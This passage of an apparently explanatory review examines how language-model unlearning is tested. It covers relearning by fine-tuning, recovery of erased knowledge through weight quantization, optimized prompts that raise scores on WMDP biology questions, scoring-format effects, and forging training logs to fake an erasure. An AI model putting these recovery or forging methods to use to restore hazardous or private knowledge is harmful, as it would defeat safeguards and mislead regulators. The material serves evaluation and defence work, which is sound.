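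However, that finding is fragile. In an earlier version of the experiment, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and the test did recover the information. A reviewer then asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger corrected the data, and the conclusion changed.

Other facts taught by fine-tuning have also come back after unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a model forget ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, then briefly trained it on questions about other authors. When these questions had the same form as the forgotten ones ("What is the full name of the author born in..."), the model again produced the forgotten authors' names. Training on other facts about the forgotten authors was less effective, even though those texts contained the names. Yoon and colleagues counted only exact full names as correct, and a model is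 very unlikely to guess a name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) had suggested that knowledge returns most strongly after training on related topics, but a re-examination found that the related texts had simply received more training steps. With equal training, meaningless filler text brought back forgotten answers about Harry Potter almost as well as text about the books did. A hospital's ordinary fine-tuning for some other purpose might therefore undo an erasure by accident.

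### What these tests cannot cover

Deeb and Roger warn that passing their test does not guarantee that the facts have been removed. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering 628 of them might not help uncover the other 157.

The test also gives an average score, while the law is concerned with each individual. One retained fact out of 157 changes the score by about 0.6 points, which can be hidden by a margin of error of up to 5.5 points. A hospital could therefore get an excellent score for its unlearning method and still have a model that retains information about a patient with a rare disease.

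Testing whether a capability is gone is even harder. The test needs facts that do not help a model work out the others, and Deeb and Roger acknowledge that an ability such as coding is hard to divide in this way. Practice on some tasks improves performance on the rest. The hospital could not test whether its model can still recognise the disease by training it on letters about 20 strangers with the disease and testing it on 20 others, because the first 20 letters would teach it the symptoms.

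### Rounding the weights

Knowledge can also return without further training. People often quantize a model, rounding its weights to save memory, so that it can run on modest hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels through methods meant to preserve their other abilities. On average, these models retained 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to lose, measured by how closely their answers matched the correct wording. After rounding to four bits per weight, they retained 83 per cent.

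The explanation lies in how little unlearning changes the weights. Rounding a block of weights to $N$ bits replaces each weight $w$ with

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in the block is 0.08 and $N$ is 4, the step $\Delta$ is 0.01. A weight that unlearning has moved from 0.0312 to 0.0308 is then rounded to 0.03, as the original weight would have been. Developers keep such changes small to avoid damaging the model. Zhang and colleagues note that unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for ordinary training of a model such as Llama 3 8B.

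Simple rounding uses only the unlearned model's own weights, so any information about the forgotten text in the rounded model was already in the unlearned one. This makes the result clearer evidence of suppression than most relearning experiments. It is also more worrying in practice, because an engineer could accidentally restore a patient's diagnosis while trying to make the model run on a smaller computer. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by using larger learning rates on selected parts of the model, but their remedy was very sensitive to its settings.

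### Newer methods

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points on the forgotten WMDP questions after a modest amount of training, and one treated with a later variant, Adaptive-RMU, did no better, regaining 30. Some of the other models in that comparison regained little because unlearning had ruined their general abilities. A small recovery is therefore weak evidence that unlearning worked unless the examiner also tests what the model should have kept.

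Several methods from 2025 and 2026 hold up better against further training. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a model that handles both images and text rose only from 29.3 to 30.6 per cent after training on a fifth of the forgotten visual data. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), which introduced JensUn, the forerunner of Peleg and colleagues' method, reports mixed results. A version with a short unlearning run rose to 58 per cent on the forgotten questions after further training. In a harder test, on the Salem witch trials, the model started with none of 20 facts, and training it on some of them brought back few of the others.

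Such figures are hard to compare because a model that rises from 25 to 45 per cent has regained more than one that rises from 40 to 50, but still has a lower final score. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares models that start from nearly the same score. The paper's new method still did better than the version without it on Deeb and Roger's test.

A failed attempt at relearning does not show that a capability is gone, because someone else may succeed by training for longer or with other settings. Deeb and Roger overcame RepNoise, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, by searching more widely for settings that worked. *Model Tampering Attacks* likewise reports that people can easily undo defences built to withstand changes to the weights.

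Even when retraining appears to recover forgotten knowledge, the result can be ambiguous. The method in *BLADE* (2026) did best of eight in one comparison on TOFU, but its results worsened after a single pass of training on the forget set. That training included the facts being tested, so a model that had never known them might also have answered better afterwards.

### When the test teaches the answer

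Feng and colleagues argue that this problem affects many of the experiments from which researchers have concluded that unlearning failed. An examiner who trains the model, or searches for a powerful prompt, may supply the knowledge and then mistake it for something the model had kept.

To show this for training, the researchers wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, ten for each. They used Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, so its training data could not have included these authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on questions about other authors. Accuracy on the new authors rose significantly, even though facts about one invented person should reveal nothing about another. The biographies presumably share patterns that help a model pick the likelier option.

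An examiner could easily misread such a rise. Suppose a developer removed all of a model's knowledge of ten authors, and the examiner then trained the model on some of the remaining 190. The score on the ten forgotten authors would go up, and the examiner would wrongly report that the model still had hidden knowledge of them.

The objection is weaker against some of the earlier results. Patterns across authors can help a model choose among four options, but they can't supply the exact full names that Yoon and colleagues required. Rounding involves no new text. Łucki and colleagues did not run the same training on a model that lacked the biology knowledge, so teaching could explain part of their result, though probably not a 30-point rise from ten texts.

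Prompts can carry information as well. Łucki and colleagues had used a computer search to find a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each WMDP biology question, raised the RMU model's score to 53.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues calculate how much such a string could hold. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, it can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}.$$

Specifying one of four options takes two bits, so giving the right answer to 55 per cent of about 1,300 questions takes

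$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The prompt is therefore long enough, in principle, to contain the answers.

The second figure is too high, because a guesser gets a quarter of the questions right by chance. By a standard formula from information theory, raising a guesser's accuracy to 54 per cent on four-option questions takes at least 0.27 bits per question, or about 350 bits for the whole test. The prompt has ample room for that, but the search that produces it can put in only information it has access to. Łucki and colleagues optimised their prompt on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search also drew on how the original model processed those six questions, which may have added some information, but it had no access to the answers to the other 1,267.

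Feng and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model that had undergone no unlearning. They trained a copy of it on the WMDP biology questions until it had practically memorised them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a prompt on that copy. Placing this prompt before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They conclude that a prompt can inject knowledge.

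Injection is only one possible explanation for the rise. The ordinary model already scored well above chance, so the prompt may have helped it use biology it already knew. Also, the copy on which they optimised the prompt had seen every answer, unlike the model that Łucki and colleagues used. The experiment gives good reason to distrust an optimised prompt that comes without a comparison, but it doesn't establish that the earlier prompt taught the RMU model anything. A model that had never learned the biology would have been a better subject, because the prompt would have had no knowledge to bring out.

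Feng and colleagues point out that the verdict can also depend on whether an examiner scores the answers by letter or by text.

They propose a principle of minimal information injection: an examiner should add as little information to the model as possible. Each study would state an "injection budget", a fixed limit on the information an attack may supply, measured in bits, for instance. They admit that present measures are rough. The limit suits prompts better than training. Ten training texts of 1,000 tokens each could hold up to 150,000 bits by the same count, a hundred times as much as the prompt, even if they were all about an unrelated subject such as gardening. Counting tokens does not measure how much of that information bears on the questions, which is what matters.

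### Giving the same training to a model that never knew

A direct way to find out what a test teaches is to run it on a model that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model's score goes from $u_0$ to $u_1$, and the never-trained model's from $c_0$ to $c_1$, then the part of the rise that the training itself does not explain is

$$(u_1 - u_0) - (c_1 - c_0).$$

In Deeb and Roger's work with invented birthdays, the model with deliberately hidden birthdays went from 35 to 83 per cent accuracy after training, a rise of 48 points. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after the same kind of training, about 6 points above guessing. About 42 points of the rise must therefore have come from knowledge already in the weights.

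The comparison is also needed to interpret the speed of relearning. Deeb and Roger point out that if a model regains an ability after 50 training steps, nobody can tell without a baseline whether 50 is few or many. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the bilingual model's quick return to Korean was meaningful only because a model that had never learned Korean took much longer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used such a control for a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes an image classifier give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain mark is in the picture. Attackers plant it by adding marked pictures to the training data. Editing the classifier's last layer made the attack look weak, but one further training step, on 120 clean pictures and 8 marked ones, restored it. The attack's success rate stayed near zero in a clean classifier given the same step, so the eight marked pictures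 alone could not have taught the rule that quickly.

Comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the data can also change a test's conclusion. In *UNO* (2025), researchers made image generators forget one category, then briefly trained them on 20 examples of it. They gave the same brief training to a generator retrained without that category. With photographs of faces, every unlearned generator produced more of the forgotten category than the retrained one did, suggesting that some of it remained. With handwritten digits, every unlearned generator produced less of it than the retrained one. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

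A model that learns a subject more slowly than one that never saw it, as in the digit result, is also unlike a retrained model. Unlearning may have made it resistant to training in general, or damaged something it needs for learning. Slow learning therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, though someone worried about weapons would welcome the resistance for as long as it lasts.

The main drawback of the control is its cost. *UNO* left out ImageNet, a much larger image collection, because training a generator on it from scratch was too expensive. For language models, a developer can sometimes use a model that already exists. For example, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered text could serve as controls for unlearned versions of the model they trained on unfiltered text.

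The hospital could easily make a control for the patient's letter by repeating the fine-tuning without it, but it would then have a retrained model and no reason to keep the unlearned one. To test whether its model had lost the ability to recognise the disease, it would need a general-purpose model trained without any text about that disease, which it could neither make nor buy. A developer can test an unlearning method on small models, where retraining is affordable, before applying it to a large one, but must then assume that the method works equally well on the large model.

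## How the answer format changes the result

A test score also depends on what the examiner counts as an answer. Most of the evidence that unlearning works, and much of the evidence that it fails, comes from multiple-choice questions. An examiner can mark these questions in several ways, and the same model may score differently depending on the method.

### One question marked four ways

Suppose the patient's rare disease is Fabry disease, and the hospital wants to know whether its model can still name the enzyme that people with the disease lack, alpha-galactosidase A. Let $q$ be the question alone, and let $p$ be a prompt that contains the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:".

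The usual method compares the probabilities of the four letters as the next token and takes the highest:

$$\hat{\ell} = \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid p).$$

This always produces an answer, even if the model would never have output a letter when left to itself. A stricter method requires the correct letter $\ell^*$ to be the likeliest of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary $V$:

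$$\arg\max_{v \in V} P(v \mid p) = \ell^*.$$

The examiner can also ignore the letters and calculate how probable the wording of each option is directly after the question:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a \in \{a_1,a_2,a_3,a_4\}} \frac{1}{|a|} \log P(a \mid q).$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in the option. Dividing by it keeps a long name from scoring lower just because each extra token lowers the total probability. With this method, the options never appear together in the model's input.

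Finally, the examiner can give the model only the question, let it write a reply $y$, and have a judge $J$ decide whether the reply contains the correct answer $a^*$. The model passes if $J(y, a^*) = 1$.

The probabilities in this table are invented:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Average log probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| A. Hexosaminidase A | 0.04 | −2.6 |
| B. Alpha-galactosidase A (correct) | 0.09 | −2.3 |
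| C. Glucocerebrosidase | 0.05 | −1.9 |
| D. Sphingomyelinase | 0.02 | −2.8 |

When scored by letter, the model is right, because B is the most likely of the four letters. But if the most likely of all tokens is "The", with a probability of 0.55, the model fails the stricter test, which requires the correct letter to be the most likely token overall. The model is also wrong when scored by text, because it picks glucocerebrosidase, the enzyme missing in Gaucher disease. If allowed to write freely, it might still answer correctly with "The missing enzyme is alpha-galactosidase A". The text method doesn't capture this because it only measures how likely each name is to come straight after the question.

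The methods also differ in what a model can score by luck. A model that guesses gets 25 per cent when it chooses an option by letter or by text, but almost nothing when it writes its own answers. A score of 26 per cent may therefore reflect complete ignorance on multiple-choice questions but considerable knowledge on written answers.

### One attack, two scores

Feng and colleagues found that the answer format changed the measured accuracy of real unlearned models. With an optimised prompt placed before each WMDP biology question, accuracy was 53.9 per cent when they scored the model's choice of letter but only 26.3 per cent when they scored its written answer. They concluded that such attacks may raise only a model's multiple-choice score and so exaggerate how much it still knows.

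The lower figure is hard to interpret because the paper describes the task in two ways. The main text refers to open-ended generation, where 26.3 per cent would mean the model had retained a fair amount of biology. The chart caption refers to the most likely text, and if that means choosing among four options, 26.3 per cent is about what random guessing would score.

Even if the model was only guessing when it answered by text, it needed some information that separates right answers from wrong ones to choose the right letter more than half the time. That information could have come from the prompt or from clues in the wording of the options, but failure in a harder format doesn't show that the model lacked it. People often recognise a name in a list that they could not have recalled.

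The formats showed a similar split after relearning. With further training, the unlearned models tended to regain the original model's accuracy when scored on answer letters but not when scored on answer text. The gap was clearest for models treated with NPO. This could mean that the training restored the models' ability to pick letters rather than their knowledge of biology. But NPO can also damage a model's ability to write, which would lower the probability of any sensible wording whether or not the model still knew the biology.

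Format also affected how much training the models needed to recover the knowledge. Feng and colleagues applied NPO to one model using multiple-choice questions, and RMU to another using running text. They then trained both models on retain-set biology in each format. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. An examiner who doesn't know which format the developer used might choose the slower one and overstate how hard the knowledge is to restore.

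The answer format can change which method looks better. For the first 100 questions in each WMDP subject, Feng and colleagues used a program to search for the shortest string of tokens that made the model answer correctly. They counted the search as a success if the string was shorter than a fixed limit, on the theory that a model needs little prompting to produce something it has memorised.

RMU and NPO both lowered the success rate slightly when the correct letter only had to be more likely than the other three, and by a large amount when it had to be the most likely of all tokens. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the rate on biology and cybersecurity, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's.

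NPO is much more likely to have made the model unstable, and therefore easier to steer towards any text, than to have taught it biology. Running the same search for one of the wrong options would test this. If equally short strings made the NPO model write wrong answers, its successes on the correct answer would not show whether it retains the biology knowledge.

### Low scores from broken answers

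A model that can no longer produce a proper answer will fail a test even if it still knows the answer. In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) applied twelve unlearning methods to the same eight-billion-weight model and tested each version on WMDP biology, using both multiple-choice and free-answer formats. A second model judged whether each free answer implied the correct one. The researchers also showed the unlearned model two examples of the expected format, so that it would not fail through bad formatting alone.

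When the models answered multiple-choice questions by letter, the NPO version scored 28 per cent and the RMU version 27, so the two methods seemed to have removed about the same amount of knowledge. In free answers, the original model was right 70 per cent of the time, the RMU version 16 per cent and the NPO version 2 per cent. NPO's lower score is weak evidence that it removed more knowledge, because the NPO version answered a question about RNA viruses by repeating "@nate".

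Fan and colleagues traced this to the models' token probabilities. NPO pushed all four letters down to similarly low probabilities and left meaningless tokens far above them. RMU kept a pattern closer to the original but changed how the letters ranked. The same wrong letter can therefore come from a model that can no longer pick out the right option or from one that has nearly stopped producing language.

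The damage extends well beyond biology, and a multiple-choice score can miss most of it. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, the original model answered 1,591 general-knowledge questions correctly in its own words, and the NPO version answered 53. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score fell only from 58.5 to 43.7 per cent. After allowing for guesses, the NPO model kept over half of its general knowledge as measured by multiple choice, but about 3 per cent as measured by answers in its own words. The two tests contain different questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. An examiner who tests the retain set only with multiple-choice questions could pass a model that is useless to doctors.

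RMU also breaks answers, though less often. Jang and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of an RMU model's replies to the biology questions began with one of the four letters, and that about 40 per cent of those were correct. The overall score then depends on what the examiner does with the other replies:

| Treatment of replies without a letter | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 16% |
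| Credit them with a guesser's 25% | 31% |
| Leave them out | 40% |

Jang and colleagues gave replies in the wrong format a score of 25 per cent, the result expected from guessing, which is why their RMU model scored about 30 per cent. A model treated with ELM got the same overall score, although 90 per cent of its replies were in the right format. An examiner who saw only the totals could not tell that the models behaved so differently.

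Jang and colleagues suspected that RMU's broken answer format masked knowledge, because its well-formed replies were more accurate. To check, they scored answers using the probabilities of the four letters, regardless of what the model had output. Across the models and prompts they tested, these scores correlated strongly with the scores from outputs, so they concluded that formatting did not generally mask the models' knowledge.

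Two scores can be highly correlated even if one is consistently above the other, so a correlation is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. But the conclusion is plausible for RMU. If the model had kept most of its knowledge and lost only the ability to format its answers, using the letter probabilities should have brought its score back towards the original model's 66.5 per cent. The well-formed replies may have been 40 per cent accurate just because RMU disrupts answers to some questions less than others, leaving both their form and content intact.

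### High scores from guessing

Guessing creates the opposite error, because it makes unlearning look less effective than it was. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random, the share of its knowledge that it has kept is

$$R = \frac{s_1 - g}{s_0 - g},$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are its scores before and after unlearning, and $g$ is a guesser's score. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent on the biology questions in the experiments by Łucki and colleagues. By simple division the model kept 46 per cent of its score. With $g$ at 25 per cent, it kept only 12 per cent of its knowledge.

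The correction for guessing matters most when scores are close to chance. In *POPS*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked unlearned models that handle both images and text. On one benchmark, unlearning had reduced accuracy from 43.5 to 40.2 per cent, a relative fall of 7.6 per cent before the correction. If the questions have four options, guessing alone would score 25 per cent. Accuracy above that level fell by about 18 per cent, so the model still had most of its knowledge before the attack began.

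The attack raised the score by 2.7 points out of a possible 3.3, to 42.9 per cent, which the paper reports as 82 per cent recovery. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 43 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so reporting such a small difference as a percentage makes the result look more certain than it is.

The formula also assumes that $g$ is 25 per cent, which is too low when the options give answers away, as they do for some WMDP biology questions. Applying the formula to O'Brien and colleagues' scores on three versions of the test shows how much this matters. Compared with a model trained on unfiltered text, the model trained with the stronger filter had about 46 per cent less knowledge by the original test, 47 per cent less with the guessable questions removed, and none with the options hidden.

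Removing the guessable questions therefore barely changed the comparison, but hiding the answer options changed it completely. The options help even a model that lacks the relevant facts, because it can use general knowledge of biology to rule out the implausible ones.

A score of 25 per cent may therefore be the wrong target. Gu and colleagues, like many others, hope to see an unlearned model score close to that level. Yet the filtered model, which had seen almost none of the material, scored 39.9 per cent on the full set of questions. If a model retrained without the forget set would score 40 per cent, an unlearned model that scores 27 behaves differently from one that never learned the subject, because it has lost the ability to use clues that a competent reader who didn't know the subject would notice. Base models differ in general knowledge, so a developer would have to establish the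 right target for its own model.

### Habits that look like forgetting

Some formats let a model learn a habit that produces wrong answers without losing any facts. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tried to make models forget claims from published papers. They wrote eight questions about each claim, two in each of four formats, and divided the questions into two sets. After unlearning on one set, a model that has forgotten the claims should also fail the other, since both sets cover the same claims.

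It mostly didn't. The table gives the results for 170 computer-science claims after unlearning by gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. An assertion-and-reason question asks whether two statements are true and whether the second explains the first. The fill-in questions print two candidate answers beside the gap, so they are in effect two-option multiple-choice questions.

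| Format | Wrong, questions used for unlearning | Wrong, other questions on the same claims | Wrong if guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 15.2% | 6.5% | 75% |
| Fill the gap | 38.6% | 17.3% | 50% |
| Assertion and reason | 50.6% | 17.6% | at least 67% |
| True or false | 67.3% | 0.0% | 50% |

Paul and colleagues observe the most forgetting on true-or-false and assertion-and-reason questions. They suggest that multiple-choice and gap-filling questions show less because they require deeper understanding. But there is reason to doubt this for gap-filling. After accounting for guessing, the model kept only about a quarter of its knowledge in that format, compared with four-fifths in multiple choice.

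The true-or-false results are the strangest. A model that knew nothing would get half of these questions wrong. After the researchers used the first set for unlearning, the model got two-thirds of that set wrong and none of the second. When they used the second set instead, it got 49.5 per cent of the second set wrong and 1 per cent of the first.

The paper's sample questions, which include one true and one false statement for each claim, suggest why. If the true statements went into one set and the false ones into the other, a model that had learned to answer "False" on these subjects would get everything in the first set wrong and everything in the second right. This explanation is inferred from the samples, but it fits the numbers better than forgetting does. The model did not answer "False" to everything, since it got only 18 per cent of true-or-false questions wrong about papers it was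 supposed to remember.

A similar habit may explain the gap-filling results, because the correct candidate comes first in the printed examples. In multiple choice, the correct letter varies between questions, so no single habit would make every answer wrong. That may be why models kept the most correct answers in this format in all six combinations of method and forget set. Errors were most common in true-or-false questions in four of the six combinations, and in assertion-and-reason and gap-filling questions in one each.

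Paul and colleagues also tested whether the position of the answer mattered by putting the options of ten questions in all 24 possible orders. Accuracy fell from 94.6 per cent before unlearning to 47.5 per cent after it, so a preference for one position could not explain the whole loss. The drop was far larger than in their main multiple-choice results, but the 240 variants came from only ten questions, which may not have been typical.

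In another experiment, an unlearned model's apparent admissions of ignorance turned out to be a preference for the last answer option. Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as the fifth and last option, and one NPO model chose it 71.0 per cent of the time. When they replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather in California, the model chose that 71.1 per cent of the time. In a separate run with the extra option in a random position, an NPO model chose "I don't know" for 19.2 per cent of questions and the irrelevant sentence for 17.7 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

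The same researchers varied the layout of the question. They say they used six variants but list seven, including a missing final cue, lower-case letters, an instruction in capitals, and labels such as "alpha" and "beta" in place of letters. In the original model, the rate of choosing "I don't know" had a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across the layouts. It rose to 12.1 points after RMU and to 22.7 after RMU followed by training to refuse. For example, a rate of 4 per cent in six layouts and 38 per cent in the seventh would give a standard deviation of about 12 points. A test that uses a single layout could therefore be very misleading about an unlearned model, even if that layout had worked well with the original.

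### Removal or confusion

*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) varies the format to test whether an unlearning method removed a fact or only hid it among false ones, which the paper calls obfuscation. If a model has learned several false birthplaces for someone but still holds the true one, it may give a false one when asked an open-ended question. It could still give the true one when a question rules out the false answers.

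The test covered ten people with Wikipedia pages and used a model with eight billion weights. The example of obfuscation was WHP⁺, which trains a model on invented passages about other people, with the target's name substituted for theirs. It worked fairly well when the model answered freely, reducing the overlap with the correct wording from 53 to 21 per cent. When given five options, however, the model still chose correctly 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 74.3 per cent before the training and 20 per cent for random guessing.

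Yes-or-no questions gave a confusing result. Asked whether each true answer was correct, the WHP⁺ model said "yes" every time. Sun and colleagues treat this as a failure to reduce accuracy. But the model also said "yes" to every false answer, so its replies carried no information. What matters in this format is the difference

$$P(\text{yes} \mid \text{true answer}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{false answer}).$$

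When the false answers were ones that WHP⁺ had not used in training, the difference was 52 points for the original model and zero for the WHP⁺ model. The yes-or-no format didn't detect the knowledge that multiple choice had revealed, because the model's tendency to say yes masked it. Multiple choice avoids this problem by making the model compare the candidate answers.

Sun and colleagues proposed a method, DF-MCQ, which trains the model to give every option of a multiple-choice question the same probability. The trained model scored 18.9 per cent on five-option questions, where guessing would score about 20 per cent, and refused to answer 92.7 per cent of open questions. They regard this as true removal. The multiple-choice score is weak evidence of that, because the method directly trains the model to give the options equal probabilities. The refusals are better evidence, because the training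 contained no open questions about these people, but a model can also refuse to answer when it still has the knowledge.

### Why the studies disagree

No answer format consistently reveals the most remaining knowledge. Multiple choice revealed the most in the experiments on scientific claims, but RMU and NPO bring multiple-choice scores on WMDP close to chance. The methods and their targets differ. Paul and colleagues trained on particular questions whose correct letters varied, and most of the knowledge behind those questions survived. RMU disrupts the activations for any text on the subject, and a list of technical answer options gives it more text to disrupt.

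Methods that teach refusal mainly change what a model writes. IDK+AP trains a model to say "I don't know" about the forget set. In the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, only 7 per cent of the treated model's free answers were correct. But when Gu and colleagues tested a treated model of the same size by having it choose a letter, it scored 70.7 per cent, almost the same as the original's 71.1. ELM may do the reverse, lowering letter scores more than free-answer scores. Jang and colleagues measured about 30 per cent by letter, while Fan and colleagues, using another base model, found that 38 per cent of free answers were still correct. Because guessing produces almost no correct free answers, that 38 per cent represents over half of the original model's knowledge.

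The findings conflict most on NPO's free answers. Feng and colleagues found them easier to elicit than the original model's, while Fan and colleagues found almost none. But Feng's team searched for a separate string of tokens to help with each question, and Fan's team asked the questions without one. A damaged model could easily write gibberish when asked normally and still respond to a tailored string. The two tests measure different things, although both papers describe their results as the model's ability to generate the answer.

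A test can also be described as free writing even though the model writes nothing. Paul and colleagues gave a model 50 open questions and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer. After unlearning, the average loss rose from 1.39 to 2.59. If that is an average per token, the typical probability of a correct token fell from about 25 to 7.5 per cent. The unlearned model is less likely to use those exact words, but it might still give the answer in other words.

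### Does an unused format matter?

Feng and colleagues accept that sensitivity to format need not be a fault in tasks where people generally prefer one format. The hospital could argue that this applies to its model, since its doctors type questions and read replies, and nobody will ever ask the model for a letter. But Feng and colleagues argue that unlearning is different because its aim is to prevent the model from producing the information in any form.

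When the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge from someone who lacks it, a developer with limited time should test a model's free-form answers before its multiple-choice answers. A person who can write four options, one of them correct, already has most of the answer. The model's choice among them adds at most two bits of information, while a free-form explanation could provide a whole procedure.

It is much weaker for a patient's diagnosis. A neighbour who suspects that the patient has one of five diseases can list all five and ask the model to choose. If the model behaved like the one treated with WHP⁺, it would pick the right one 37 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A program could also work through a catalogue of rare diseases, five at a time, and then run further rounds among the diseases the model picked. This would let it extract a diagnosis that the model can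 recognise but not state. The EDPB's test covers all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and a list of diseases is an ordinary one.

The answer format can also change after an erasure has been tested. A hospital might test an erasure only in conversation, then later connect the model to software that offers doctors a short list of diagnoses and records the model's choice. The erasure would not have been tested in that format.

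### A table of leakage

Feng and colleagues recommend that every study of unlearning publish a cross-format leakage matrix, a table showing how much of the information meant to be erased can still be recovered in each answer format. Sun and colleagues report enough detail to build a small one. Each figure below is the share of the original model's knowledge that remained, after subtracting what a model without that knowledge would score. Nobody measured this baseline for free answers, so the free-answer figures are upper limits.

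| Method | Free answers | Yes or no | Five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHP⁺ | at most 40% | 0% | 31% |
| DF-MCQ | at most 20% | 23% | −2% |

Each method appears to have erased the information in one column of the table, but its result in another is doubtful. A developer could favour WHP⁺ by publishing only the yes-or-no results, or DF-MCQ by publishing only the multiple-choice results. Showing both in one table makes such selective reporting harder. DF-MCQ's 23 per cent is worth checking next, because it comes from only 23 questions with true answers and may be due to chance. With a different set of false answers, the difference between its "yes" rates shrank from 12 points to between 3 and 8.

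Such a table also needs results from the same tests on the retain set, because a model that outputs gibberish would score low on every test. As with relearning tests, it needs a row for a model that never learned the material.

Low figures in every column cannot prove that the knowledge is gone, only that these tests did not find it. Adding columns helps but also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, a model that had lost the knowledge would appear to leak it in at least one comparison 64 per cent of the time.

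The averages in the table can also hide a leak about one person. The 36.7 per cent for WHP⁺ is an average over five pairs of people. For one pair, the model chose correctly 18 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. For another, it was right 72 per cent of the time, up from 49 per cent before unlearning.

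## What evidence other than behaviour can support a claim of erasure

Tests of a model's answers cannot settle whether a letter has been erased from its weights, so a regulator or a patient may want other evidence. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argued that inspecting the weights cannot settle this either, because different training data can produce the same weights.

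### Forging a training log

Each training step depends only on the average gradient of a small batch of examples, so two batches that share no examples can shift the weights by almost the same amount. Thudi and colleagues compare a model to a Lego castle built from bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants theirs back, nobody can tell from the castle whose brick is in it.

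A training log seems to be better evidence. It records the weights after each step and the examples used in that step. A regulator can check a step by rerunning it from the previous weights on the recorded examples and comparing the result with the next saved weights. The regulator has to allow for a small difference, because computers may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently.

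Suppose a dishonest hospital never retrains its model. It takes the log of the original run and finds the batches that contain the patient's letter. For each one, it draws many random batches from the other 9,999 letters and picks

$$\tilde{B}_t = \arg\min_{B \subset D_r} \lVert w_{t+1} - g(w_t, B) \rVert,$$

where $w_t$ and $w_{t+1}$ are the saved weights before and after the step, and $g(w_t, B)$ is the result of running the step on batch $B$. The hospital writes $\tilde{B}_t$ into the log in place of the real batch. If the remaining error is within the regulator's tolerance, the log appears to record training without the letter, although the weights are exactly as they were. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

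In a test on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, forged steps using batches of 1,000 images produced weights that differed from the recorded ones by only about a millionth. Larger batches made forging easier, because the averages of large random batches resemble one another.

They concluded that unlearning makes sense only as a property of a procedure, and that a model's owner can prove at most that it ran a suitable one. This argument does not undermine certificates, because they already describe procedures, but somebody still has to verify that the owner ran the certified procedure.

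### How well forgeries survive checking

Later researchers found forging harder than this experiment suggested. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the results of honest recomputation vary and compared that variation with the errors left by known forging methods. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the variation from honest recomputation in standard 32-bit arithmetic. A regulator who set the tolerance carefully would catch such a forgery.

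Forging a log is easier when only one patient requests erasure, because the forger has to replace only one letter in each affected batch. In this case, the errors ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the honest variation. With batches of 100 and a less precise number format called bfloat16, some forgeries were no further off than an honest recomputation. Suliman and colleagues also found forging easier when the model already predicted the example well, because such an example barely changes the weights. A letter about a rare disease probably changes them more, so the hospital might find it harder to forge a log that omits it than one that omits a routine letter.

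The tolerance is hard to choose if the regulator doesn't have the same hardware as the hospital. In one of Suliman and colleagues' examples, a regulator using a tolerance that suits one graphics chip would reject a genuine log from another, because the difference between the chips is about 100 times larger. A regulator with the original hardware and software can demand an exact match. In 2023 Baluta and colleagues proved that the forging methods then known could not achieve one.

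Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, asked how common suitable replacement data are. They proved that, under certain conditions, the volume of data points that can imitate a given gradient to within $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to

$$\epsilon^{(d-r)/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of measurements in each record and $r$ is a smaller number that depends on the model. For a linear regression on 100 measurements, $r$ is 2, so a tolerance ten times stricter reduces this bound by a factor of $10^{49}$. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which a statistical test might detect. The theorem treats records as points in a continuous space, however, and medical letters full of stock phrases fit that picture badly.

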